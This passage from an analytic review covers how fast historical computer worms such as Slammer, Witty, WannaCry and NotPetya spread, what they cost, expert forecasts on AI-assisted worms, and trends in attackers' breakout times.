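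Slammer was easy to remove because it existed only in a machine's memory and a reboot cleared it, according to Route Fifty's *Sapphire signals a new type of threat, experts say* (2003). Many operators disconnected their servers, installed Microsoft's patch (dated 10 July 2002 by the NRC), and turned the servers back on with few ill effects.

Network operators also reacted fast by human standards, and many sites were blocking the worm's packets within an hour. Slammer was close to an ideal case for this defence because its packets were easy to recognise and used a port (a numbered channel for one kind of traffic) that carried little else of importance. If it had used the port for web traffic, blocking that port could have done more harm than the worm. But the filters only relieved the congestion, because even the earliest came long after Slammer had infected almost every host it was going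 to infect. Moore and colleagues concluded that no response that depends on a person could have limited the number of infected hosts.

The congestion also made the attack conspicuous. Moore and colleagues thought that if the worm had scanned for only ten minutes, people would have needed hours or days to identify the attack and might never have found many of the compromised machines. An attacker who wanted to control those machines would have had much more time to do so than the worm needed to infect them.

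### Predictions of fifteen minutes and thirty seconds

Researchers predicted very fast worms before one appeared. In 2001, Nicholas Weaver, then a graduate student at Berkeley, described a worm that could infect every vulnerable machine in the world in about 15 minutes, as Science News reported soon after Code Red. He called it a Warhol worm, after Andy Warhol's remark about everyone's 15 minutes of fame. In *Flash Worms* that August, Staniford (2001) announced a variant that he thought could do the same in under 30 seconds.

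Staniford and colleagues later tested the first idea in a simulation with 300,000 vulnerable hosts. A worm that scanned ten addresses a second behaved much like Code Red. Raising the rate to 100 cut the infection time to less than an hour. A Warhol worm with the same scan rate started from a list of 10,000 addresses and spent fewer scans on hosts that were already infected. It infected 99.99 percent of the population in roughly 15 minutes.

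Most of that gain came from starting on more hosts. By the logistic formula, a worm that makes 100 scans a second needs about 52 minutes to reach 99.99 percent infection if it starts on one host, and about 30 minutes if it starts on 10,000. The rest of the gain must come from less duplicated scanning.

These results assumed that every host could reach every other and that the network never became congested. Jose Nazario, a critic on the same mailing list, complained that believers in Warhol and flash worms did not understand basic dynamics, and Staniford replied in a message titled *Flash Worms and congestion* (2001). Slammer partly vindicated both of them. Congestion cut its scan rate per host by about four-fifths, but it still spread faster than the predicted fifteen minutes, with a quarter as many vulnerable hosts as in the simulation and no sign that its author had given it a list of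 targets. Its scan rate of thousands a second more than made up for the lack of a list.

### Half a second, in simulation

A flash worm starts with the addresses of nearly all vulnerable hosts. *The Top Speed of Flash Worms* (Staniford, Moore and colleagues, 2004) concluded that the thirty-second estimate, a rough calculation, was far too long. In its simulations of a flash version of Slammer with one million vulnerable hosts, the worm infected 95 percent of them in 510 milliseconds and 99 percent in 1.2 seconds, averaged over 100 runs. If the worm had to set up a connection with each host first, as Code Red did, the times rose to 1.3 and 3.3 seconds.

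A flash worm would spread faster than Slammer did mostly because it starts with a list of vulnerable hosts instead of trying random addresses. With 75,000 vulnerable hosts among 4.3 billion addresses, Slammer needed about 57,000 tries on average to reach each one. A worm with a perfect list needs only one packet per host, so it could infect a million hosts with about a million packets. At its peak, Slammer sent about 55 million packets a second. The flash worm would finish before it could congest the internet's main links, so its speed would depend mainly on how long packets take to travel. In the measurements the researchers used, the average one-way delay was 103 milliseconds, but a few parts of the internet took seconds to reach, which is why the last few percent of hosts took so long.

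The half second depends on some generous assumptions, the most important being that the attacker already has an accurate list of vulnerable machines. It excludes the time needed to compile that list. Staniford and colleagues estimated in 2002 that scanning the entire address space over a fast link would take about two hours. A list also goes out of date as owners patch or replace their machines. In the simulated design, if 10 percent of the listed addresses were not vulnerable, the worm would fail to infect about 19 percent of the list, including those 10 percent. It would also miss any vulnerable machines that were not on the list.

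Bandwidth is the other large assumption. Nicol (2006), in *Top speed of flash worms revisited*, points out that the result depends on finding and using well-connected hosts, beginning with one that can send 750 megabits a second. According to the formula in the 2004 paper, a first host with a tenth of that capacity would take about 0.7 seconds longer to send its own packets, and the total time would more than double. The hosts that pass the worm on also have to be fast. The 2004 paper assumes they send 2,700 packets a second and equates this with a connection of about 1 megabit, but 2,700 packets of 404 bytes come to nearly 9 megabits a second. That was a lot for a home connection in 2004, though many universities and companies could manage it.

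Even if these assumptions were off by a factor of ten, the worm would finish within seconds. The same paper cites calculations by Hindocha and Chien that a worm spreading through instant-messaging contact lists could infect 500,000 machines in 6 to 157 seconds, depending on how the contacts were connected. All these times cover only infection, and they are theoretical because nobody had reported a flash worm in the wild when Staniford and colleagues wrote.

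### Witty

The Witty worm tested some of these predictions in March 2004. It attacked firewalls and other security software made by Internet Security Systems, and began spreading the day after the vulnerability became public. Like Slammer, it was limited by bandwidth, but its packets were longer and many of its victims had ordinary broadband connections. *The Spread of the Witty Worm* (Shannon and Moore, 2004) estimates that the average infected host sent 357 packets a second, rising to 970 at the height of the outbreak.

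They estimated the vulnerable population at no more than about 12,000 hosts. In *Witty once more*, a post from the security company F-Secure, Mikko (2004) thought this was too low, because many machines damaged themselves before anyone could see them scanning and others were behind additional firewalls. Before Slammer, attackers had regarded a population of 20,000 or fewer as a poor target for a scanning worm, since random scans would so rarely find a vulnerable host. Moore and colleagues predicted that a worm as fast as Slammer could infect 20,000 hosts in under an hour. Witty infected most of its 12,000 in about 45 minutes, so using uncommon software had given its victims little protection.

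Kumar, Paxson and Weaver (2005), in *Exploiting Underlying Structure for Detailed Reconstruction of an Internet-scale Event*, give the time as 75 minutes, which is also how long their recordings ran. They worked out how each copy generated its random numbers, which let them calculate how many packets a host had sent between any two that reached the network telescope in San Diego. They found that the telescope's connection filled up after about 800 seconds and that it then missed nearly 30 percent of the traffic. Fast worms can therefore look slower than they are. The researchers also found that, because of a mistake by its author, Witty never tried about 10 percent of internet addresses.

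Witty overwrote random parts of its victims' disks, and half of the infected hosts had stopped transmitting within 12 hours. Filtering and repairs contributed, but Shannon and Moore think the main cause was the worm crashing its own hosts. These crashes left whoever released the worm little time to use the machines.

The most disputed part of the outbreak is its first ten seconds, when the telescope recorded 110 infected hosts. Shannon and Moore calculated that the chance of a single copy finding so many that quickly was less than 1 in 10^607. They concluded that the attacker had used a list of vulnerable hosts or had broken into them beforehand. Kumar and colleagues supported the list explanation. Twelve of the hosts that appeared in the first ten seconds had addresses that Witty could never have generated, and the early victims included a group at a US military base.

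With 12,000 vulnerable hosts and 970 scans a second, the logistic formula shows that a head start of this size would have cut the time to infect 90 percent of them from 71 minutes, starting with one host, to 42 minutes, starting with 110. The second figure is close to the observed 45 minutes, but partly by luck, because the worm, like Slammer, started faster than a constant scan rate allows and then slowed down. Kumar and colleagues found that about a third of the typical victims were infected after 1,000 seconds, when the formula predicts only about an eighth of all vulnerable hosts.

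Errata Security (2014) disputes that there was a list. Some of the vulnerable products were sensors that inspect all the traffic on a link, so a packet sent to any address on that link could infect them. The US Army had many such sensors, some monitoring enormous address ranges, and managed them through addresses belonging to one base. A sensor that monitors 16 million addresses is 16 million times as likely to receive a random packet as a host with one address, so Shannon and Moore's tiny probability doesn't apply. The sensors' monitoring of other addresses also explains how Witty could infect hosts whose own addresses it never tried.

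Errata Security tested this with the leftover data from each host's memory that Witty used to pad its packets. Later copies inherited some of this padding from earlier ones, so if the attacker had infected a hundred hosts directly, the packets should have contained about a hundred variants, but there were only two. Kumar and colleagues had themselves noted that such sensors would catch the worm much sooner than ordinary hosts. The padding is more direct evidence, and it makes a list unlikely unless the attacker forged the padding. Errata Security thought that only data on how many sensors the Army had could rule out forgery.

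If that account is right, many researchers were wrong to treat Witty as a real-world example of a worm with a prepared list. Witty still provides some evidence about the delays in the flash-worm simulation. Errata Security traced one chain of infection that passed through four generations of hosts in the first third of a second, with less than a millisecond between many of the steps.

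## Worms that spread inside organisations: WannaCry and NotPetya

Code Red, Slammer and Witty spread mostly between unrelated machines on the internet that ran the same vulnerable software. The two large worms of 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, did most of their damage inside the private networks of hospitals, drug makers and shipping companies. Hosts in such a network are close together and accept each other's requests, and one administrator's password often gives access to thousands of them. NotPetya collected these passwords, which let it infect fully patched hosts. WannaCry couldn't do that, but one exposed machine could let it into a network full of unpatched ones.

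### A leaked exploit

Both worms used EternalBlue, an exploit for the file-sharing software in older versions of Windows. It worked without any action by the victim and gave the attacker the highest level of access to the machine. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had developed it by 2012 and spied with it for at least five years. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers then stole it, along with other NSA tools.

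Halstead and Righetti (2026) use public reporting to reconstruct the timeline in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017, after a warning from the NSA. About 400 million computers were vulnerable at the time. The Shadow Brokers published the exploit on 14 April. WannaCry appeared on 12 May and NotPetya on 27 June, so owners had 59 days to install the patch before the first worm and 105 before the second.

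### 12 May 2017

WannaCry was ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands money for the key. The first infections appeared at about 07:44 UTC on a Friday. Each copy scanned its local network and random internet addresses for new victims.

WannaCry probably entered organisations through machines that offered Windows file sharing to the internet. Softpedia's *WannaCry Started with a Hunt for Public-Facing SMB Ports, Not Phishing* quotes Adam McNeil, an analyst at the security company Malwarebytes, who thought the attackers had searched for such machines first and then let the worm spread through the networks behind them. He concluded this partly because nobody had produced an infected email and users reported finding their machines already infected when they arrived at work.

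Before encrypting anything, each copy of WannaCry tried to reach a gibberish web address and stopped if it got an answer. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed the address and registered it at about 15:03 UTC, without knowing that this would switch the worm off. It is unclear why the worm's North Korean developers included the check, but Hutchins later suggested that the worm had escaped before they finished it.

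Halstead and Righetti report about 230,000 infections by then and a doubling time of about 1.2 hours. Working backwards from those two figures gives a rough timetable for the day:

| Time (UTC) | Infected hosts, if the number doubled every 1.2 hours |
|---|---|
| 08:00 | 4,000 |
| 09:00 | 7,000 |
| 10:00 | 13,000 |
| 11:00 | 23,000 |
| 12:00 | 41,000 |
| 13:00 | 72,000 |
| 14:00 | 130,000 |
| 15:00 | 230,000 |

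The top of this table can't be right if the worm started on a single host, because at that rate it would have needed 21 hours to reach 230,000 hosts. The attackers may have released it on thousands of hosts at once, which would fit McNeil's account. Or it may have grown much faster at first, as the earliest copies got into large organisations and found hundreds of vulnerable hosts on the same networks.

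WannaCry can spread much faster on a local network than it did worldwide. In *How Fast Does Malware Leveraging EternalBlue Propagate?*, Nguyen, Alain and colleagues released it ten times on a test network of 50 Windows 7 machines. It infected them all in about 14 minutes on average, so the number of infected machines doubled about every two and a half minutes, nearly 30 times as fast as in the worldwide outbreak. Growth in the test was not really exponential, perhaps because 50 machines are too few. In nearly a fifth of cases, less than 50 seconds passed between a machine being infected and it infecting the next one.

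Worldwide, WannaCry spread about a third as fast as Code Red and far more slowly than Slammer, which is the main reason one person could still limit the outbreak seven hours after it began.

The counts of victims are rough. Europol, the European Union's police agency, said that weekend that the worm had hit at least 150 countries. The figure of 230,000 hosts comes from a retrospective by the security company Symantec. After Hutchins registered the address, his employer, Kryptos Logic, could count infections, because every new copy of the worm with an internet connection tried to contact it. The company used this traffic to estimate that the kill switch had prevented 14 to 16 million infections and reinfections. This estimate can include the same machine many times, because the worm could repeatedly infect an unpatched machine. It also leaves out the seven hours before the address was registered,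 when the worm was doing most of its harm.

Copies of WannaCry that could not reach the kill switch's address went on encrypting files. Some firewall operators and internet providers seem to have blocked the address because they mistook it for part of the attack, which put the machines on their networks at greater risk.

### Hospitals in England

England's National Health Service (NHS) was among the best-documented victims because government auditors investigated the attack. *Cyber attack hit more than a third of trusts*, published by HFMA, an association of health service finance staff, gives the auditors' main figures. The attack affected 81 of the 236 trusts, which run hospitals and other services, and infected another 603 organisations, including 595 family doctors' practices. Five emergency departments had to send some patients elsewhere.

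The best-known figure, 19,000 cancelled appointments, is an estimate. NHS England identified 6,912 cancellations, according to Business Matters, including urgent referrals for at least 139 people who might have had cancer. Health service organisations reported no harm to patients and no stolen data. But nobody knows how many family doctors' appointments were cancelled, ambulances diverted or test results delayed, so the absence of reported harm is fairly weak evidence that no patients were harmed.

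The ICO's *NHS cyber attack*, from Britain's data protection regulator, records that the worm's main spread was over by Friday afternoon, but cancellations continued until the following Thursday. The National Audit Office's *Investigation WannaCry cyber attack and the NHS* describes staff working through the weekend to prevent a second wave when people turned on their computers on Monday. No health service organisation paid the ransom, as far as the Department of Health, NHS England and the National Crime Agency knew. Over the next four months, officials found another 92 organisations, including 21 trusts, that had contacted the kill-switch address. Some may have been checking their own security, but others had probably run a copy of the worm, which the kill switch stopped before it locked anything.

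### An update for accounting software

Sandworm, a Russian military hacking group, had started work on NotPetya by December 2016. The group got into victims' networks through M.E.Doc, an accounting program that about 80 percent of Ukrainian companies used, partly to send tax data to the government.

The fullest account of the break-in is in *Merck & Co., Inc., et al. vs. Ace American Insurance Company* (2023), a decision by the Superior Court of New Jersey Appellate Division in a lawsuit between the drug company Merck and its insurers. The attackers had access to the M.E.Doc developer's source code and update system before 14 April 2017, at least 74 days before they released the worm. They added a backdoor to the program's updates. A Merck server in Ukraine regularly checked for updates automatically and downloaded the altered versions. The attackers could then send commands into the networks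 of Merck and other companies, and receive information back, in traffic that looked like routine update checks.

NotPetya arrived through a software update, even though installing updates promptly is the usual advice for avoiding worms. The update also gave the attackers a hidden way to run code in the networks of many companies, which is closer to control than most worms achieve. They gave up this access on 27 June, when NotPetya encrypted files and the records a computer needs to start. It displayed a ransom note, but paying could not bring the data back.

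NotPetya had two ways to spread inside a network. It used EternalBlue and a related NSA exploit on hosts without the March patch. To reach patched hosts, it took passwords from the memory of machines it had already infected and logged in with ordinary administrative tools. It reached at least 64 countries without spreading across the internet from one organisation's network to another's, because the private networks of large companies cross borders. Its victims included several big Russian companies, among them the oil producer Rosneft.

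The usual estimate of about 670,000 infected hosts has a weak basis. An anonymous expert at a Ukrainian security company estimated 500,000 for Ukraine from the cases he had worked on. Halstead and Righetti scale this up using another company's estimate that Ukraine had 75 percent of the infections.

Halstead and Righetti, citing a book by the journalist Andy Greenberg, report that a Ukrainian bank lost 90 percent of its computers to NotPetya and an American hospital network lost every Windows system. The Ukrainian post office lost 70 percent of its computers, even though staff were trying to shut machines down. Most of these computers were behind firewalls, so a worm that only scans the internet would have found very few of them.

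### Where the speeds come from

The most detailed speed figures are for Merck's global network, where about 10,000 machines were infected within 90 seconds of the initial infection, about 20,000 within five minutes, and more than 40,000 in the end. The court in Merck's insurance case included these numbers in an account that draws on both sides' experts, while SecurityWeek's *Court Rules in Favor of Merck in $1.4 Billion Insurance Claim* attributes the 90-second figure to Merck. The appeal was about whether an exclusion for warlike acts applied to the attack, so neither side had much reason to check how fast the worm had spread.

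Going from one host to 10,000 in 90 seconds requires a doubling time of about 6.8 seconds, as fast as Slammer or faster. The next doubling took three and a half minutes. The initial speed is hard to reconcile with the laboratory results of Nguyen and colleagues, who also tested NotPetya. It took more than 20 minutes to spread from the first machine to a second. It then infected about one host every five seconds, always from the first machine, and had infected all 50 after 24 minutes. At that pace, it would have infected 18 hosts in 90 seconds.

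The laboratory test probably understates what NotPetya could do in a real company. The passwords it stole from the first machine did not work on any of the others, so the test measured only the exploit. At Merck, an administrator's password could have let the worm log in to many hosts, each of which could have attacked others. Merck's 90 seconds may also have begun with the first visible damage, after the worm had already spent some time looking for hosts. If so, the figure is a reasonable guide to how long Merck's staff had to react, but not to how long the worm needed after it arrived.

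Two even shorter times are widely repeated, often by security vendors such as HYPR. NotPetya reportedly brought down a large Ukrainian bank's network in 45 seconds and infected part of a transport hub in 16 seconds. Both figures appear in Greenberg's WIRED article *The Untold Story Of NotPetya, The Most Devastating Cyberattack In History* (2018) and come from ISSP, a Ukrainian security company that had its own equipment at the hub. Some retellings say the whole hub, not just part of it, was infected in 16 seconds.

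| Network | Reported speed | Origin | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merck | 10,000 hosts in 90 seconds, 20,000 in five minutes | Merck and the experts in its lawsuit | What counted as the initial infection |
| Large Ukrainian bank | Network down in 45 seconds | ISSP, through WIRED | How many hosts it had, and when the clock started |
| Part of a Ukrainian transport hub | Fully infected in 16 seconds | ISSP, through WIRED | How many hosts that part contained |
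| 50 test machines, NotPetya | 24 minutes | Nguyen and colleagues | Stolen passwords did not work |
| 50 test machines, WannaCry | 14 minutes | Nguyen and colleagues | A small, uniform network |

ISSP was in a position to know, but the two times can't be turned into a rate without the number of hosts. Sixteen seconds would be remarkable only if the worm infected many machines in that time. Merck's figure is better evidence of high speed because it includes a count of machines. For most purposes, it hardly matters whether the true time was 90 seconds or ten minutes, since few companies can find a worm, agree on what to do and disconnect their offices within ten minutes.

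### Ten days to rebuild

The shipping company Maersk had M.E.Doc on a single computer in its Ukrainian operation, which was enough to let NotPetya into its network. WIRED's figures for Maersk mostly describe the response. Staff needed more than two hours to disconnect the company's global network, and by then they were mainly protecting whatever the worm had missed. Rebuilding 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs took about ten days, and some staff worked on the recovery for nearly two months.

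The worm had also wiped almost all of Maersk's domain controllers, the servers that record who may log in to what. Without a copy of that data, the company could not rebuild its network. One controller survived, in Ghana, because a power cut had taken it offline shortly before the attack. Boing Boing's *The true story of Notpetya* (2018) quotes Greenberg's account of how the backup reached London. It was several hundred gigabytes, and sending it to Britain over the Ghana office's slow connection would have taken days. Nobody in the office had a British visa, so one employee flew to Nigeria and handed the hard drive to a colleague, who took it to London.

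Spreading takes minutes and recovery takes weeks partly because a worm is small enough to cross a slow connection quickly, while the data needed for recovery may not be. The rest of the difference is the time people need to rebuild machines, check that they are clean and decide in what order to restore them. NotPetya's speeds are all for disabling computers, since the attackers did not try to keep control of the networks they hit.

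### What the worms cost

Halstead and Righetti estimate the damage at about $1 billion for WannaCry and $10 billion for NotPetya, possibly the two most expensive cyberattacks ever. The NotPetya estimate relies on a study by Crosignani and colleagues, who added up $1.8 billion in losses reported by eight companies outside Ukraine and estimated that businesses further down the supply chain lost another $7.3 billion in revenue. Their total leaves out governments and every Ukrainian company, but it counts a sale as lost even if a competitor made it instead. A cruder method, which starts from a Ukrainian minister's claim about lost national income, gives $2.6 billion.

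The WannaCry estimate is much less certain. Halstead and Righetti get $1 billion by scaling up the costs to English hospitals, and about $4 billion by assuming that each infection cost as much as one of NotPetya's. In a footnote, they scale up health service costs in a simpler way and get between $4.4 billion and $68 billion.

They also ask what would have happened without the kill switch, or if NotPetya had not mainly targeted Ukraine. If WannaCry had kept doubling every 1.2 hours, it would have infected 24 million hosts after eight more hours and 444 million after 13, at a cost of $3.9 trillion. Halstead and Righetti consider this too high, and 444 million is more than the 400 million computers that could have been vulnerable. Under the logistic equation with the same growth rate, the worm would have reached half of those 400 million after about 13 more hours and 90 percent after about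 17. This still assumes that nobody had installed the patch or unplugged any computers over the weekend.

Their other methods give lower totals:

- If NotPetya had cost every country the same share of its income as the minister claimed for Ukraine, the damage would have been $408 billion.
- If it had destroyed 5 percent of the world's computers, as one official said it did in Ukraine, replacing them would have cost $25 billion. (This looks like a slip, since they assume 100 million computers at $500 each, which is $50 billion.)
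- The insurance market Lloyd's imagined a ransomware worm that spreads by email and encrypts 30 million computers or more. It put the damage at $85 billion to $193 billion.

Halstead and Righetti estimate roughly $100 billion in damage for a worst case in 2017. They discount the highest estimates partly because damage doesn't grow in proportion to infections. A company that has lost a tenth of its computers may already have stopped work, so losing the rest adds less damage.

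### Are powerful exploits the bottleneck?

Few attackers could have written EternalBlue. Halstead and Righetti call exploits like it "elite", meaning that they need no action from the victim, run the attacker's code remotely, give administrator privileges or higher, and work on more than ten million systems. They argue that a shortage of such exploits is the main thing that stops more people from releasing worms like WannaCry.

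Their best evidence is that the only two major worms they know of since 2009 both appeared within eleven weeks of the NSA leak. The time and money needed to get an exploit also support their argument. NSA analysts reportedly spent almost a year on EternalBlue, and brokers now pay $1 million to $7 million for an elite exploit, while ransomware like WannaCry's sells for about $1,000.

But the leak also shows that an exploit is not enough. From 14 April 2017 anybody could download EternalBlue, and there must have been plenty of hobbyists who would have enjoyed causing chaos with it. Both destructive worms came from states all the same, and even North Korea's was full of errors. An unknown developer did release a worm called EternalRocks, built from seven of the leaked tools. It had no destructive payload, and its author withdrew it within weeks after the press noticed. Halstead and Righetti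 themselves give an individual professional hacker only an 8 percent chance of completing the rest of a destructive worm within a year if somebody else supplies the exploit. (They put the chance of such a hacker developing the exploit at 0.1 percent.)

NotPetya is also an awkward example for Halstead and Righetti's argument because it entered through a hijacked update and reached patched hosts with stolen passwords, neither of which requires an elite exploit. Russia probably had exploits of its own, too. As Halstead and Righetti acknowledge, the leak may have mattered because it let states use a powerful exploit without giving up one they were saving for espionage. If so, states had lacked the willingness to use such exploits more than the ability.

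To estimate how much AI might change this, they surveyed cybersecurity experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Twenty-one people, eight of them experts, answered the first round in July and August 2025. Seventeen, only four of them experts, answered a second round that winter. The first round included a scenario in which AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit within three months. In that scenario, the median expert saw a 41 percent chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026, and the median superforecaster saw a 15 percent chance. Both figures were at least three times what each group expected without further progress in AI.

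The study surveyed so few experts that one person changing their mind could move the median noticeably, and it chose them because they were easy to recruit. The respondents also expected $10 billion to $15 billion of worm damage in an ordinary year, about ten times the historical average, which Halstead and Righetti find implausible. The threefold increase is probably more informative than the percentages. It covers only worms that people write with AI's help, because the study excluded worms that can change their own code after release, which rules out AI-driven worms.

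Respondents also forecast when AI would reach that level. The report's summary gives medians of 2031 for experts and 2029 for superforecasters, but its main text gives 2032 and 2030. Halstead and Righetti say these forecasts "now appear conservative", because the respondents answered before Anthropic previewed its Mythos model in April 2026. Given a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos produced 181 working exploits, whereas an earlier Claude model had produced two in several hundred attempts. None of the exploits Anthropic described had all four elite features, but Halstead and Righetti could not rule out that a model as capable as Mythos would already meet their threshold if it were openly downloadable and had no safeguards.

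### Why there have been so few since

Large worms used to be common. The researcher Tom Johansmeyer has compiled a dataset that runs to 2023 and includes 17 major ones. Thirteen date from 1999 to 2004, and the only ones after Conficker in 2008 date from 2017. A worm qualifies only if somebody publicly claimed that it did more than $800 million of damage, and many of those claims are unreliable. Halstead and Righetti still think the decline is real, because they see no reason why people would have exaggerated less over time.

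One cause is that the old methods stopped working. Most of the early worms travelled as email attachments, which filters now catch. Microsoft made automatic updates the default in 2004, so fewer hosts stay vulnerable for long. Windows also became harder to attack, and Microsoft said it knew of no Windows 10 users infected by WannaCry. Attackers today would probably need to combine three or four exploits to do what EternalBlue did alone. Security software now relies less on recognising known malicious code and more on spotting unusual behaviour, such as one computer suddenly contacting hundreds of others.

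Halstead and Righetti calculate a historical rate of about 13 percent a year from the two worms of 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya. They treat the worms as independent events, although both followed from the same leak. Counting them as one event would halve the rate and make it little more than a guess, since it would be based on a single event.

Attackers have also had reasons not to release worms. WannaCry's payment system worked so badly that its known accounts received only about $250,000, whereas North Korea stole $81 million in a single targeted attack on Bangladesh's central bank. A criminal with 200,000 victims has to negotiate with all of them and attracts police attention in every country where they live. States risk hitting their allies or themselves, as Russia did with NotPetya, and have not released a comparable worm since.

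Conficker shows how strong these deterrents can be. The Ukrainian criminals behind it built a botnet of about ten million computers, far more than WannaCry or NotPetya infected. It drew so much attention from security researchers that its owners never used it for a major attack.

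## Breakout time: from the first machine to the second

NotPetya spread to patched machines by logging in with stolen passwords. People who break into networks by hand do the same, and breakout time is how long they take to get from the first machine to a second. CrowdStrike, which introduced the measure, credits AI for the latest fall in its average for criminal groups, from 48 minutes in 2024 to 29 in 2025. Breakout times have almost certainly fallen, but the averages come from an unusual selection of intrusions, and most of the decline happened before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

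### What the intruder is doing

The first machine an intruder breaks into is almost never the one they need, as Scott Taschler, a product marketing director at CrowdStrike, wrote when breakout time was a new measure. It might be a receptionist's laptop, when the intruder wants customer records on a server that the receptionist can't open. According to CrowdStrike's *First-Ever Adversary Ranking in 2019 Global Threat Report* (2019), before intruders move on, they see what else is on the network, try to gain administrator rights, and collect passwords that work on other machines.

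An intruder who arrives with an administrator's password can skip most of this work. *Speed Wins When Identity Fails* (Feminella and Keyes, 2026), a report by the security company ReliaQuest, found that 47 percent of the incidents the company investigated in 2025 began with high-privilege access. Intruders may not need special tools to reach the second machine either. In ReliaQuest's incidents from 2024, they most often moved by remote desktop, the Windows feature that lets staff use one computer from another (Quinn, *Cyber-attack ‘Breakout Time’ Now Less Than 30 Minutes*). The feature is already there and accepts the stolen password, so the intruder looks much like an administrator at work.

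Intrusions of this kind have become the norm. CrowdStrike calls an attack malware-free if its first step puts no malicious file on the disk, which includes logging in with stolen credentials. By its count, such attacks made up 39 percent of the total in 2017 and 51 percent in 2019, and CrowdStrike reported that 82 percent of its detections in 2025 were malware-free. (The company has counted sometimes attacks and sometimes detections, so the trend is rough.)

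### The yearly averages

| Year of the intrusions | Average breakout time | Intruders counted | Fastest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1 hour 58 minutes | All kinds | Not given |
| 2018 | 4 hours 37 minutes | All kinds | Not given |
| 2019 | 9 hours | All kinds | Not given |
| 2020 | 4 hours 28 minutes | Not stated | Not given |
| 2021 | 98 minutes | Criminals | Not given |
| 2022 | 84 minutes | Criminals | 7 minutes |
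| 2023 | 62 minutes | Criminals | 2 minutes 7 seconds |
| 2024 | 48 minutes | Criminals | 51 seconds |
| 2025 | 29 minutes | Criminals | 27 seconds |

(All figures are CrowdStrike's, some of them as the trade press reported them.)

The average breakout time rose steeply for two years after CrowdStrike (2018) published the first figure, reaching nine hours. CrowdStrike's *2020 Global Threat Report* (2020) attributes the rise to a surge in criminal intrusions, which were then much slower than those by governments. State groups had hardly changed their pace. A shift like this can double the average even if no group slows down. For example, if criminals always take ten hours and state groups always take two, the average is 4.4 hours when 30% of intrusions are criminal and 9.2 hours when 90% are.

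The fall began with the 2020 figure, which comes from Infosecurity Magazine's *Concern as Attacker “Breakout” Time Halves in 2020*. For 2021, CrowdStrike (2022) gave an average for criminals only, as has every edition since, starting with the *2023 Global Threat Report Executive Summary* (CrowdStrike, 2023). The 2021 row therefore isn't strictly comparable with the rows above it.

Published figures for the same year don't always agree. CRN's *5 Big Things To Know From CrowdStrike’s 2024 Threat Report*, the source of the seven-minute record, gives an average of 79 minutes for 2022 rather than 84, perhaps because CrowdStrike also publishes a threat-hunting report that covers different months. IT World Canada's *Hackers move from initial compromise to a second host in 90 minutes* described the 2021 average of 98 minutes as slightly above the 2020 average, but the 2020 average was almost three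 times as long. The comparison may have been with the 92 minutes that CrowdStrike (2021) announced that September.

The record breakout time has fallen faster than the average. CrowdStrike (2024) reported a record of just over two minutes, and said that one intruder began installing reconnaissance tools 31 seconds after getting in. The record fell to 51 seconds in CrowdStrike (2025) and to 27 seconds in CrowdStrike (2026).

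CrowdStrike describes the latest fall in average breakout time, from 48 minutes to 29, as a 65 percent increase in speed. This is equivalent to a 40 percent cut in time (19/48), because speed is the inverse of time and 48/29 is about 1.65. In general, if the time falls by a fraction d, speed rises by d/(1 − d), which is always larger than d.

Journalists sometimes confuse an increase in attackers' speed with a drop in breakout time. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attacker Breakout Time Falls to Just One Hour* reported that the average time dropped by 35 percent in 2023, from 84 minutes to 62. The time dropped by 26 percent, which is equivalent to a 35 percent increase in speed.

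CrowdStrike doesn't seem to have published a newer average. In September 2026 its head of intelligence, Adam Meyers, was still quoting 29 minutes and 27 seconds (Nicole, 2026, *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes*). The summary of the company's August report (CrowdStrike, 2026) gives no average breakout time, but it describes a criminal group that stole data less than five minutes after taking over an account. Stealing data from an online service may not require a second machine, so breakout time can miss some of the fastest thefts.

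### The 2018 ranking and the 1-10-60 rule

CrowdStrike once published breakout times by country. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike report says breakout time for threat actors is increasing* gives the averages for 2018:

- Russian state groups took 18 minutes and 49 seconds.
- North Korean groups took 2 hours and 20 minutes.
- Chinese groups took 4 hours.
- Iranian groups took more than 5 hours.
- Criminals of all nationalities took nearly 10 hours.

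Russia's hackers were faster in 2018 than the average criminal was in 2025. It is hard to know how reliable the ranking is. CrowdStrike said it drew on more than 30,000 breach attempts, but the averages include only intrusions in which the company saw lateral movement and could tell who was responsible. There must have been far fewer of those, and some countries' averages may be based on only a handful.

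CrowdStrike wanted defenders to use these breakout times as deadlines. Under its "1-10-60 rule", a security team should detect an intrusion within one minute, understand it within ten and remove the intruder within an hour. That target was demanding but sensible when the average intruder took two hours to break out. Even in 2019, though, CrowdStrike conceded that an hour might be too long against Russian groups. Few organisations came close to the target. In a survey that CrowdStrike commissioned or ran, organisations needed an average of 162 hours to detect, investigate and contain an incident.

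To judge how often an hour is enough, one needs to know how breakout times vary around their mean. CRN India's *One potential intrusion is identified every 7 minutes* reports a useful pair of numbers from 2022: criminals took 84 minutes on average, but 30 percent of them broke out in under 30 minutes. A very simple model matches this. If an intruder who is still on the first machine has the same chance of breaking out in each minute, the share who have broken out by time t is

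1 − e^(−t/m)

where m is the mean. With m = 84 and t = 30, the formula gives 30 percent.

Under this model, half of all intruders break out within 0.69 times the mean, which would be 58 minutes in 2022 and 20 minutes in 2025. With a mean of 29 minutes, about 29 percent would break out within ten minutes and 87 percent within the hour that the 1-10-60 rule allows.

Matching one number is weak evidence for a model, and this one probably overestimates how many intruders are extremely fast. It implies that one in 65 breakouts in 2025 took 27 seconds or less. CrowdStrike times thousands of intrusions, so it would have seen many breakouts that fast, yet 27 seconds was its record. The model is likely to be more reliable for the middle of the distribution. Even if it is somewhat inaccurate there, a defender who took an hour to respond would have been too slow to stop most criminal intrusions in 2025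 from reaching a second machine.

### What other companies measure

ReliaQuest, which also measures from initial access to lateral movement, reported an average of 48 minutes for 2024, the same as CrowdStrike. For 2025, Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Accelerates Attacker Breakout Time to Just Four Minutes* gives ReliaQuest's average as 34 minutes, "29% quicker" than the year before. That percentage is a reduction in time, so it is comparable to CrowdStrike's 40 percent, not its 65 percent.

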